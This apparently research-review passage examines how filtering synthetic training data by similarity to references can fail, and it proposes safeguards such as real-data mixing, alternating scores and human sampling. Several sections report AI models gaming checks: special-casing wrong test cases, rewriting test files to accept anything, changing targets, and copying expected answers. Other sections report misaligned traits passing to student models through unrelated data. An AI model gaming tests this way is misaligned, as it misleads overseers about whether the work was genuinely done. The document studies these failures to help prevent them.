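The filters described so far go wrong because their scores measure quality imperfectly. Another problem would remain even if the scores were perfect, because a filter often compares only part of each output with the reference answer, such as the final number in a worked solution, while the model trains on the whole output.

Suppose a generator writes some reasoning $z$ and then an answer $a$ to a question $x$. Training on this example raises

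$$\log p(z, a \mid x) = \log p(z \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, z)$$

Comparing an output with the reference answer checks only the answer $a$. Training also makes the reasoning more likely, whatever it contains, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer.

On hard problems, models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, and a filter that checks only the final answer would keep all of these outputs. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. All the reasoning in the training data was valid. On problems like those in training, less than 1% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning, but on the hardest problems the share was 31.6%. More than half of this invalid reasoning passed every check of syntax and arithmetic.

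### Honest programs that taught cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model could learn to cheat from data in which every answer was honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 instead of 0 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. An otherwise correct program can pass such a test only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as cheating.

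1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to cheat and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems, the reasoning and the honest programs.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, cheating fell, as expected after training on honest programs.

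The reasoning in the examples is the likely cause. It mentions a test case in half of the 146 examples, states an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and points out that one of the tests is wrong in 20%. In one example, the model plans to return the first of three numbers in some cases "to comply with the provided assertions", then writes an ordinary program that correctly returns the largest. A filter that checks the program would accept this example. The model reasons this way in response to an instruction in the prompt, so training on the examples with that instruction removed teaches it to do so without being asked.

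Training on honest examples can increase cheating, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a model writes about passing the tests in 10% of its solutions, and cheats in 50% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall cheating rate is 6.8%. After training, it writes about passing the tests in 40% of its solutions, and cheats in 30% of those and 1% of the rest. Cheating is now less likely in both kinds of solution, but the overall rate has risen to 12.6% because the kind with more cheating is four times as common.

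This would also explain why the effect differed between models. Training on the same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often cheated before training, cheated less. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

One objection from readers of the forum post was that the language model judging which programs were cheats might have missed some. The researchers replied that they had read many of the examples themselves and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model picked either an honest program or a cheating one. Hidden cheats are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

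Another reader thought the result would be only slightly surprising if all the reasoning was as suspicious as the published excerpts. The researchers drew ten examples at random and judged two to be that suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. After they ran the wider analysis of the reasoning, a reader still thought the share that mentioned tests was "quite a big proportion". The objection makes the result less surprising, but a developer whose filter checks only the final program would still miss the suspicious reasoning.

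A third suggestion was that filtering had removed the problems where cheating came naturally, leaving those where the model talked about cheating because it had no good way to cheat. The researchers replied that they could usually find an honest solution with ten attempts per problem, even where cheating was common.

The most informative follow-up would be to train on the same programs without the reasoning, but nobody has yet reported doing this. If cheating still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. Azarbal and colleagues agreed the experiment would be valuable. They tested only one coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

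*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* later used the same method in reverse. It generated outputs under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained models on those outputs paired with prompts that permitted it. The resulting models misbehaved less, which supports the idea that the mismatch between the generation and training prompts matters.

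Developers can create such a mismatch by accident, for example by removing STaR's hints before training. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar case, in which some of the training reasoning referred to the "ground truth". Seeing the correct diagnosis had led the teacher model to second-guess itself in its reasoning, and the student model copied this habit. The student corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.28 for the teacher. Filtering out the references to the ground truth reduced the student's rate to 0.15.

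### Passing the test without solving the problem

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few cheats get through. The model has to combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives and returns two files, one for its solution and one containing the program that tests the solution. It can therefore pass by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target. The researchers can detect either trick by checking the arithmetic against the original problem.

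The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter synthetic data. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of the kept solutions, fewer than 200, though nobody had told it to. The researchers fine-tuned several models on this data and then trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test.

The clearest comparison comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on the filtered solutions left its cheating rate near zero, so a check at that stage would have found little wrong, but subsequent reinforcement learning raised the rate to 96%. When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the process, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems honestly.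 Fine-tuning on a dataset that was almost 99% correct was therefore enough to make the model cheat after reinforcement learning, although Feng and colleagues' theory would place that dataset far on the safe side of the breakdown point.

The same data had much less effect on some other models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The researchers therefore tried higher shares of cheats in sets of 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it reached that level faster with higher shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at cheating about 19% of the time with a 5% share, and roughly half the time with the higher shares. However, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, apparently the same model, reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions may have reduced its cheating.

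The few cheats in the data also seem to have taught a particular method of cheating. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reported that it could find no solution and rewrote the test to accept anything. (83 − 96/6 − 10 is a solution.) The smaller Qwen model, trained only by reinforcement learning, changed the target to 175, a number it could reach. The two models differ in size as well as training, but o4-mini had also cheated by altering the test.

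The cheating spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. On these problems, the model usually copied expected answers from the visible tests instead of rewriting the tests, so it had learned something more general than a single way to cheat.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

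Readers could find the cheats in Countdown-Code by checking the arithmetic, and the talk of tests in the previous experiment by reading the reasoning. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the data doesn't reveal the problem. A "student" model trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model can pick up one of the teacher's traits even if the outputs have nothing to do with that trait.

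*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the subliminal learning procedure and repeats part of it. A prompt or fine-tuning gives a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything malformed or related to the trait. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher trains on the remaining sequences. It then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on numbers from a model that was not given the trait.

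Worse traits can pass on in the same way. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students trained on numbers from teachers that gave malicious answers became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that correct-looking reasoning from such teachers had the same effect, but reasoning from ordinary teachers did not.

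Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at identifying which ones carried a trait. The later study supports him, since a simple classifier trained to distinguish sequences from a teacher model that favoured pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

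A shared starting model helps to explain the effect. Suppose the teacher is the student's starting model plus a small change $\delta$ in its weights. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by $\delta$:

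$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so learning to imitate the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. This doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. The argument doesn't apply if the two models started from different weights, and Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the starting models differed.

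Newer evidence makes this condition less strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained thousands of small student models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how often a student's preference for that animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
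|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one.

The effect also varies by model and trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that named Trump from about 0.06% to 78%. A Ministral model hardly changed for any trait, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants after training on an elephant-loving teacher's numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when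 they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the prompt changed. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer without LoRA in a very small model, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact is too strong, but it is clearly fragile.

Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random one, drawn to match how often the teacher had used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in their Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, and similar earlier experiments had found almost none. Where the effect survives, the trait lies in small differences in frequency across thousands of examples rather than in any single sequence, so a filter that accepts or rejects one example at a time can't find it.

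Retraining over several rounds may not remove such a trait quickly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on one another's outputs and found that a trait passed to the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

### What a match with the reference guarantees

If an output is identical to its reference answer and the student trains only on the text, the example teaches what the reference would have taught, including any faults. The generator can then influence the student only through which examples survive filtering. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that a trait could pass to the student through which prompts survive, in which case the filter itself would transmit it, but the evidence is weak so far.

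The guarantee also fails if training uses more than the text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teacher models to give harmful responses about medicine or sport, then used them to train Llama-3.1-8B students. After training on a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, students gave harmful responses 25.6% of the time, up from 6.7% for the original model. The researchers then replaced the teacher's solutions with the dataset's own reference solutions, which would get a perfect score on any similarity measure, but trained each student to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. These students still gave harmful responses 21.8% of the time.

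Most outputs that pass the filter match their references only in part. When a summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.6, roughly 40% of its words have no match in the reference, and the model also trains on those words. The invented age in the summary of the Sri Lankan election was one of these unmatched words. Plain summaries are safer than worked solutions in that they contain no separate reasoning that the score ignores.

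Feng and colleagues' news experiment met the main condition for subliminal learning, because the generator and the retrained models all started from Llama-2. Any method that trains a model on its own outputs also meets this condition. But their generator differed from Llama-2 only because of its training on BBC summaries, so there is no reason to think it had a harmful trait to pass on. The risk is greater when developers generate data under special instructions, or with a model whose earlier training they don't know. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that, even with filtering, both the prompt and the generating model affected which traits the student picked up. A similarity score can't detect either influence directly, because it is calculated from only the output and the reference.

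## Ways to make the filter more reliable

Each known safeguard addresses only some of a filter's faults. Several limit the damage its mistakes can do without making the filter more accurate.

### Mixing real data into every round

Repeated filtering pushes a model towards whatever the filter prefers. Ferbach and colleagues prove that real data can limit this drift if developers add enough of it in every round. Suppose a share $s$ of each training set is selected synthetic data and the rest is reference data, such as human text. The next model is then

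$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

where $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which selection changes the frequency of output $x$. Picking one output in $K$ can't make anything more than $K$ times as common, so $H_t$ never exceeds $K$.

Mixing real data into each training set limits how far a habit can spread through filtering. If the training sets are entirely synthetic and the filter keeps one output in eight, a habit found in 0.1% of outputs could reach 51% after three rounds. If only 10% of each set is synthetic and the habit appears in 0.1% of the real data, the real data contributes 0.09 percentage points and the synthetic data contributes at most 0.8 times the habit's previous share. The habit can then reach 0.17% after one round but can never pass 0.45%.

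In general, no output can become more than $(1-s)/(1-sK)$ times as common as it is in the reference data. Ferbach and colleagues express this as a limit on the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le \log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

This holds only if $s$ is below $1/K$, which is demanding. If users pick one image in four, synthetic data must make up less than a quarter of the training data. If a filter keeps one summary in eight, the limit is 12.5%.

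The average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, still stays above its starting value. The guaranteed gain is only $s(1-s)^2$ times the guaranteed gain from one round without real data, where $s$ is the synthetic share of the data. This factor is 8% when a tenth of the data is synthetic and peaks at about 15% when a third is. The actual gain may be larger. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a third of the data was synthetic, and the distance guarantee covers that share only if $K$ is 2. The average reward nevertheless rose and then levelled off, while the classes stayed roughly balanced.

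Even a little human data also seems to help with text. When Zhu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of human and synthetic text, most of the increase in perplexity came from removing the last of the human text, which raised the average from about 28 to 52.

The reference data can also be saved outputs from the original model, which cost nothing extra to collect. The guarantee then keeps the model close to the original, including its faults. Similarly, if human summaries are full of unsupported details, the model will keep learning to add them. Real data limits how far a bad filter can change a model, but it doesn't correct the direction of that change. The share of real data also has to stay constant, because the protection fades if developers add the original data once and then keep adding synthetic data.

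### Alternating between scores

If one score makes every choice, the outputs that maximize it eventually crowd out the rest. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proposes using two scores and picking one of them at random for each selection. If the filter uses $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise, and has many candidates to choose from, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

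The averages in the denominators protect rare outputs. If outputs that score high on $r_1$ become scarce, the average of $e^{r_1}$ falls and each remaining one gets a bigger boost. Adding the two scores would not have this effect, because the sum is a single score that favors whichever outputs rank highest on it.

The method works only if the scores disagree strongly enough. Suppose a generator writes two kinds of summary, and each score is $R$ times as likely to select a summary of the kind it favours as one of the other kind. The share of the kind that $r_1$ favours settles at $(q(R+1)-1)/(R-1)$, or at zero if that is negative.

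| $R$ | Long-run share if the filter uses $r_1$ half the time | Long-run share if the filter uses $r_1$ a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 13% |
| 100 | 50% | 19% |

The paper proves a more general version of this result under three conditions. The outputs that do best on each score must do clearly worse on the other, the original model must already produce both kinds, and all other outputs must become less common in every round. A compromise that does fairly well on both scores can violate the last condition and displace both kinds. In a simulation, this happened when the two scores' ideal outputs were close together.

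The researchers repeated Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds, varying the number of rewarded classes. FID (lower is better) was 100 with one rewarded class, 77.6 with two and 35.9 with five. Some of this improvement comes from the setup itself, since rewarding five classes preserves more variety than rewarding one.

Uneven mixtures did worse than the theory suggests. When the filter used one class's reward 30% of the time and the other's 70%, the class entropy was only 0.04, about the same as with a single reward. A 30/70 mixture of the two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the less favoured class had almost disappeared.

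A test with three learned measures of image quality is more informative, because none of them targets a class. FID fell from 60–72 with one measure to 52–58 with two and about 44 with all three. The images stayed varied on a given measure mainly when that measure was used in the selection.

The researchers also retrained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds, selecting data by a helpfulness score, a safety score, or the two in alternation. Selecting by one score made the model worse on the other. Alternating kept both scores competitive and the wording more varied, with about 60% of word pairs distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for a single score. Perplexity on held-out text still rose, but by less than with a single score.

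Nobody has reported alternating between ROUGE and another metric, and doing so wouldn't necessarily improve the summaries. A filter that alternated between ROUGE-1 and an entailment score could keep some summaries that guess details in the reference that the article doesn't support, and others that only copy the article's first sentence. Requiring every summary to pass both tests would remove more of these, but the two tests would then act as a single stricter filter and no longer protect variety.

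### Filtering within categories

A filter that ranks a whole dataset favours easy inputs. Yi and colleagues avoided this in their handwriting experiment by selecting images separately for each digit. Their generator took the digit as an input, so they knew each image's category.

In the earlier example of equally good summaries of routine and unusual news stories, keeping the top 12.5% overall produced a training set of 95% routine stories. Keeping the top 12.5% of each group instead keeps the 50/50 mix.

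Ranking within groups also lowers the average ROUGE-1 score of the kept summaries from about 0.53 to 0.49. However, these summaries score 1.65 standard deviations above their group's average, compared with 1.36 for those kept by the overall ranking. The overall ranking selects mostly summaries of routine stories, so it includes weaker summaries of those stories. If differences within a group partly reflect quality, ranking within groups selects better summaries, even though a developer who looked only at average ROUGE would prefer the overall ranking.

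The evidence for selecting within each digit is mostly indirect. Yi and colleagues did not report a comparison with selecting across all digits. It also can't fully protect unusual handwriting, because an unusual 7 still has to compete with ordinary 7s. Finer categories would help, and the finest option is to keep the best of several outputs for every input, as in best-of-eight selection. Adding a minimum score can remove the worst outputs, but some hard inputs would again be lost.

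### Testing with a different score

A model trained on filtered data tends to look best on the metric used for filtering, so researchers often evaluate it with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues found that this doesn't help much if the two metrics are related. For example, COMET and BLEURT are both neural networks trained on similar data, and their scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75. Choosing translations by BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF almost as much as choosing them by COMET did.

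Filtering with a language model as the judge can also raise that judge's scores without improving the data. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese-to-English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06. A second judge, InstructScore, also rated the chosen translations slightly higher. But scores on two other metrics fell, from 81.6 to 80.8 on COMET and from 49.8 to 47.0 on chrF. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that the translations improved.

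Pombal and colleagues' correction, MintAdjust, estimates what the compromised score would have been without interference:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its outputs.
2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores.
3. For the system that did use COMET, replace the actual COMET scores with these predictions.

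If selecting by COMET has raised the COMET score but not the other scores, the prediction leaves out most of that increase. The method needs no human ratings.

The researchers tested it on WMT24, the 2024 competition in which the Tower system came first by automatic scores but not by human judgment. The table shows how closely each score matched people's comparisons between Tower and other systems, including how confident the comparisons were, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The strong systems were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

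| Score | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust was no better than plain COMET overall and only slightly better among strong systems. Replacing a compromised metric doesn't help if the replacement is less accurate. Tower had chosen its outputs by COMET, but surprisingly, switching from COMET to xCOMET or MetricX still made the ranking a little worse.

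The best of 18 versions of MintAdjust reached 0.866, but all 18 were tried on the same data, so this result probably overstates how well the method works. Versions that used only chrF and BLEU to predict COMET scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The test covered only systems that choose their final outputs by a score, not models trained on filtered data.

The same idea could work for a ROUGE filter. A developer could take summaries from an unfiltered model and learn to predict their ROUGE-1 scores from an entailment score, a learned similarity score and a judge's rating. If the filtered model's summaries averaged 0.34 when the prediction was 0.31, the extra 0.03 would be suspect. However, if none of the three scores reflects a particular fault, the prediction won't reflect it either.

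### Having people rate a sample

Human ratings can settle cases where automatic scores disagree, as they did in the translation study by Tan and colleagues. The four annotators marked errors and gave ratings, and each rated every passage so that differences between annotators wouldn't distort the comparison.

Choosing the best of 1,024 translations raised the average rating of all five models, from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest. The human reference translations averaged 73.5, which suggests that the largest model had little left to gain from resembling them more closely.

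The annotators rated only English-to-Japanese translations. They would have been more useful for Icelandic, where the selection score failed badly. For one sentence, the score rose from 0.30 with a single candidate to 0.80 with the best of 1,024, but the selected translation was almost entirely in Chinese, which anyone would have noticed at a glance.

A small sample is enough to catch a common fault but not a rare one. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects 1%, the chance is 39%. Comparing two similar models takes a larger sample. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on the share of wins is about 14 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5.

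Developers should sample the discarded outputs as well as the kept ones, because they can find out what good material the filter throws away only by reading the discards. Reading samples won't catch every problem, because number sequences that pass on a teacher model's traits look harmless to people as well as to the filter.

### Editing human text instead

Another option is to change a little of a human text instead of selecting from generated text. Zhu and colleagues turned to this after trying selection. They had picked the synthetic documents whose word patterns most resembled human text, but training on those worked only about as well as training on unselected synthetic text.

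ToEdit uses a language model to calculate the probability of each token in a human-written document, given the preceding tokens. Where the probability is at least 99%, the model samples a new token from its eight most likely options. All other tokens stay the same, which preserves the unusual parts of the text. Replacing unlikely tokens instead worked worse in a biomedical test, where changing those with a probability of 10% or less gave an average score of 35.7, compared with 38.7 for the standard method.

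The edits must be very sparse. In the biomedical data, 27% of tokens had a probability of at least 90%, so at most 27% could qualify for editing. A model that assigns a token 99% probability will nearly always draw the same one again. If it samples from its ordinary probabilities, fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000 change.

This may explain why most of the gains are small. When Zhu and colleagues continued training the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B on specialist text, editing raised its average score from 38.8 to 40.9 in biomedicine and from 47.9 to 50.2 in finance. For Llama-3-8B, the gains in those fields were under one point. In six fine-tuning tests, the gains ranged from 0.25 to 0.47 points, so some could be due to chance.

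The paper also argues that editing prevents collapse. In a linear regression model, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round replaces all the data, but editing keeps it below twice the first round's error. This bound holds only if the total amount of editing stays limited, because editing every data point in every round is the same as replacing the data. A more detailed version of the bound assumes that the amount of editing shrinks by a constant factor each round.

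Yi and colleagues later listed token editing as another way to avoid collapse, but in their experiments they compared filtered retraining only with unfiltered retraining. Editing also can't replace a reference filter in every case, because it needs human text for every example and wouldn't fix most faults in reference summaries. ToEdit preserves improbable tokens, such as a first name that appears in a BBC summary but not in the article.

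### A procedure for developers

No experiment has tested these safeguards together. A developer who wants to filter by similarity to reference answers could reasonably proceed as follows.

1. Check a few dozen references against their inputs, and compare them with the generator's outputs. If the outputs are already better, don't filter by similarity. Most XSum references contain unsupported details, and a similarity filter rewards outputs that reproduce them.
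2. Have people judge a few hundred random outputs before filtering, then calculate how often the filter keeps the good ones and the bad ones. In one study of question answering, only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong really were.
3. Select within each input, or at least within each category. Otherwise easy examples take over, as in the self-generated data where about half the examples came from the easiest of five levels.
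4. Inspect everything the model will train on, including any reasoning, and keep the prompts the same for generation and training. GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest programs because of the reasoning that came with them.
5. Train one comparison model on a random selection of the same size and another directly on the references. Without the first, it's impossible to tell what the filter contributed, and the second may turn out to be better and cheaper.
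6. Test the models with scores unrelated to the filter, and have people compare their outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Filtering English-to-Chinese translations by xCOMET raised the trained model's xCOMET score by about five points, but its BLEURT score fell slightly.
7. If there will be more rounds, include a fixed share of real data in each one and repeat the human check every time. Stop when the ratings stop improving, even if the filter's score is still going up. In the handwriting experiment, one measure of quality kept improving long after another had started to get worse.
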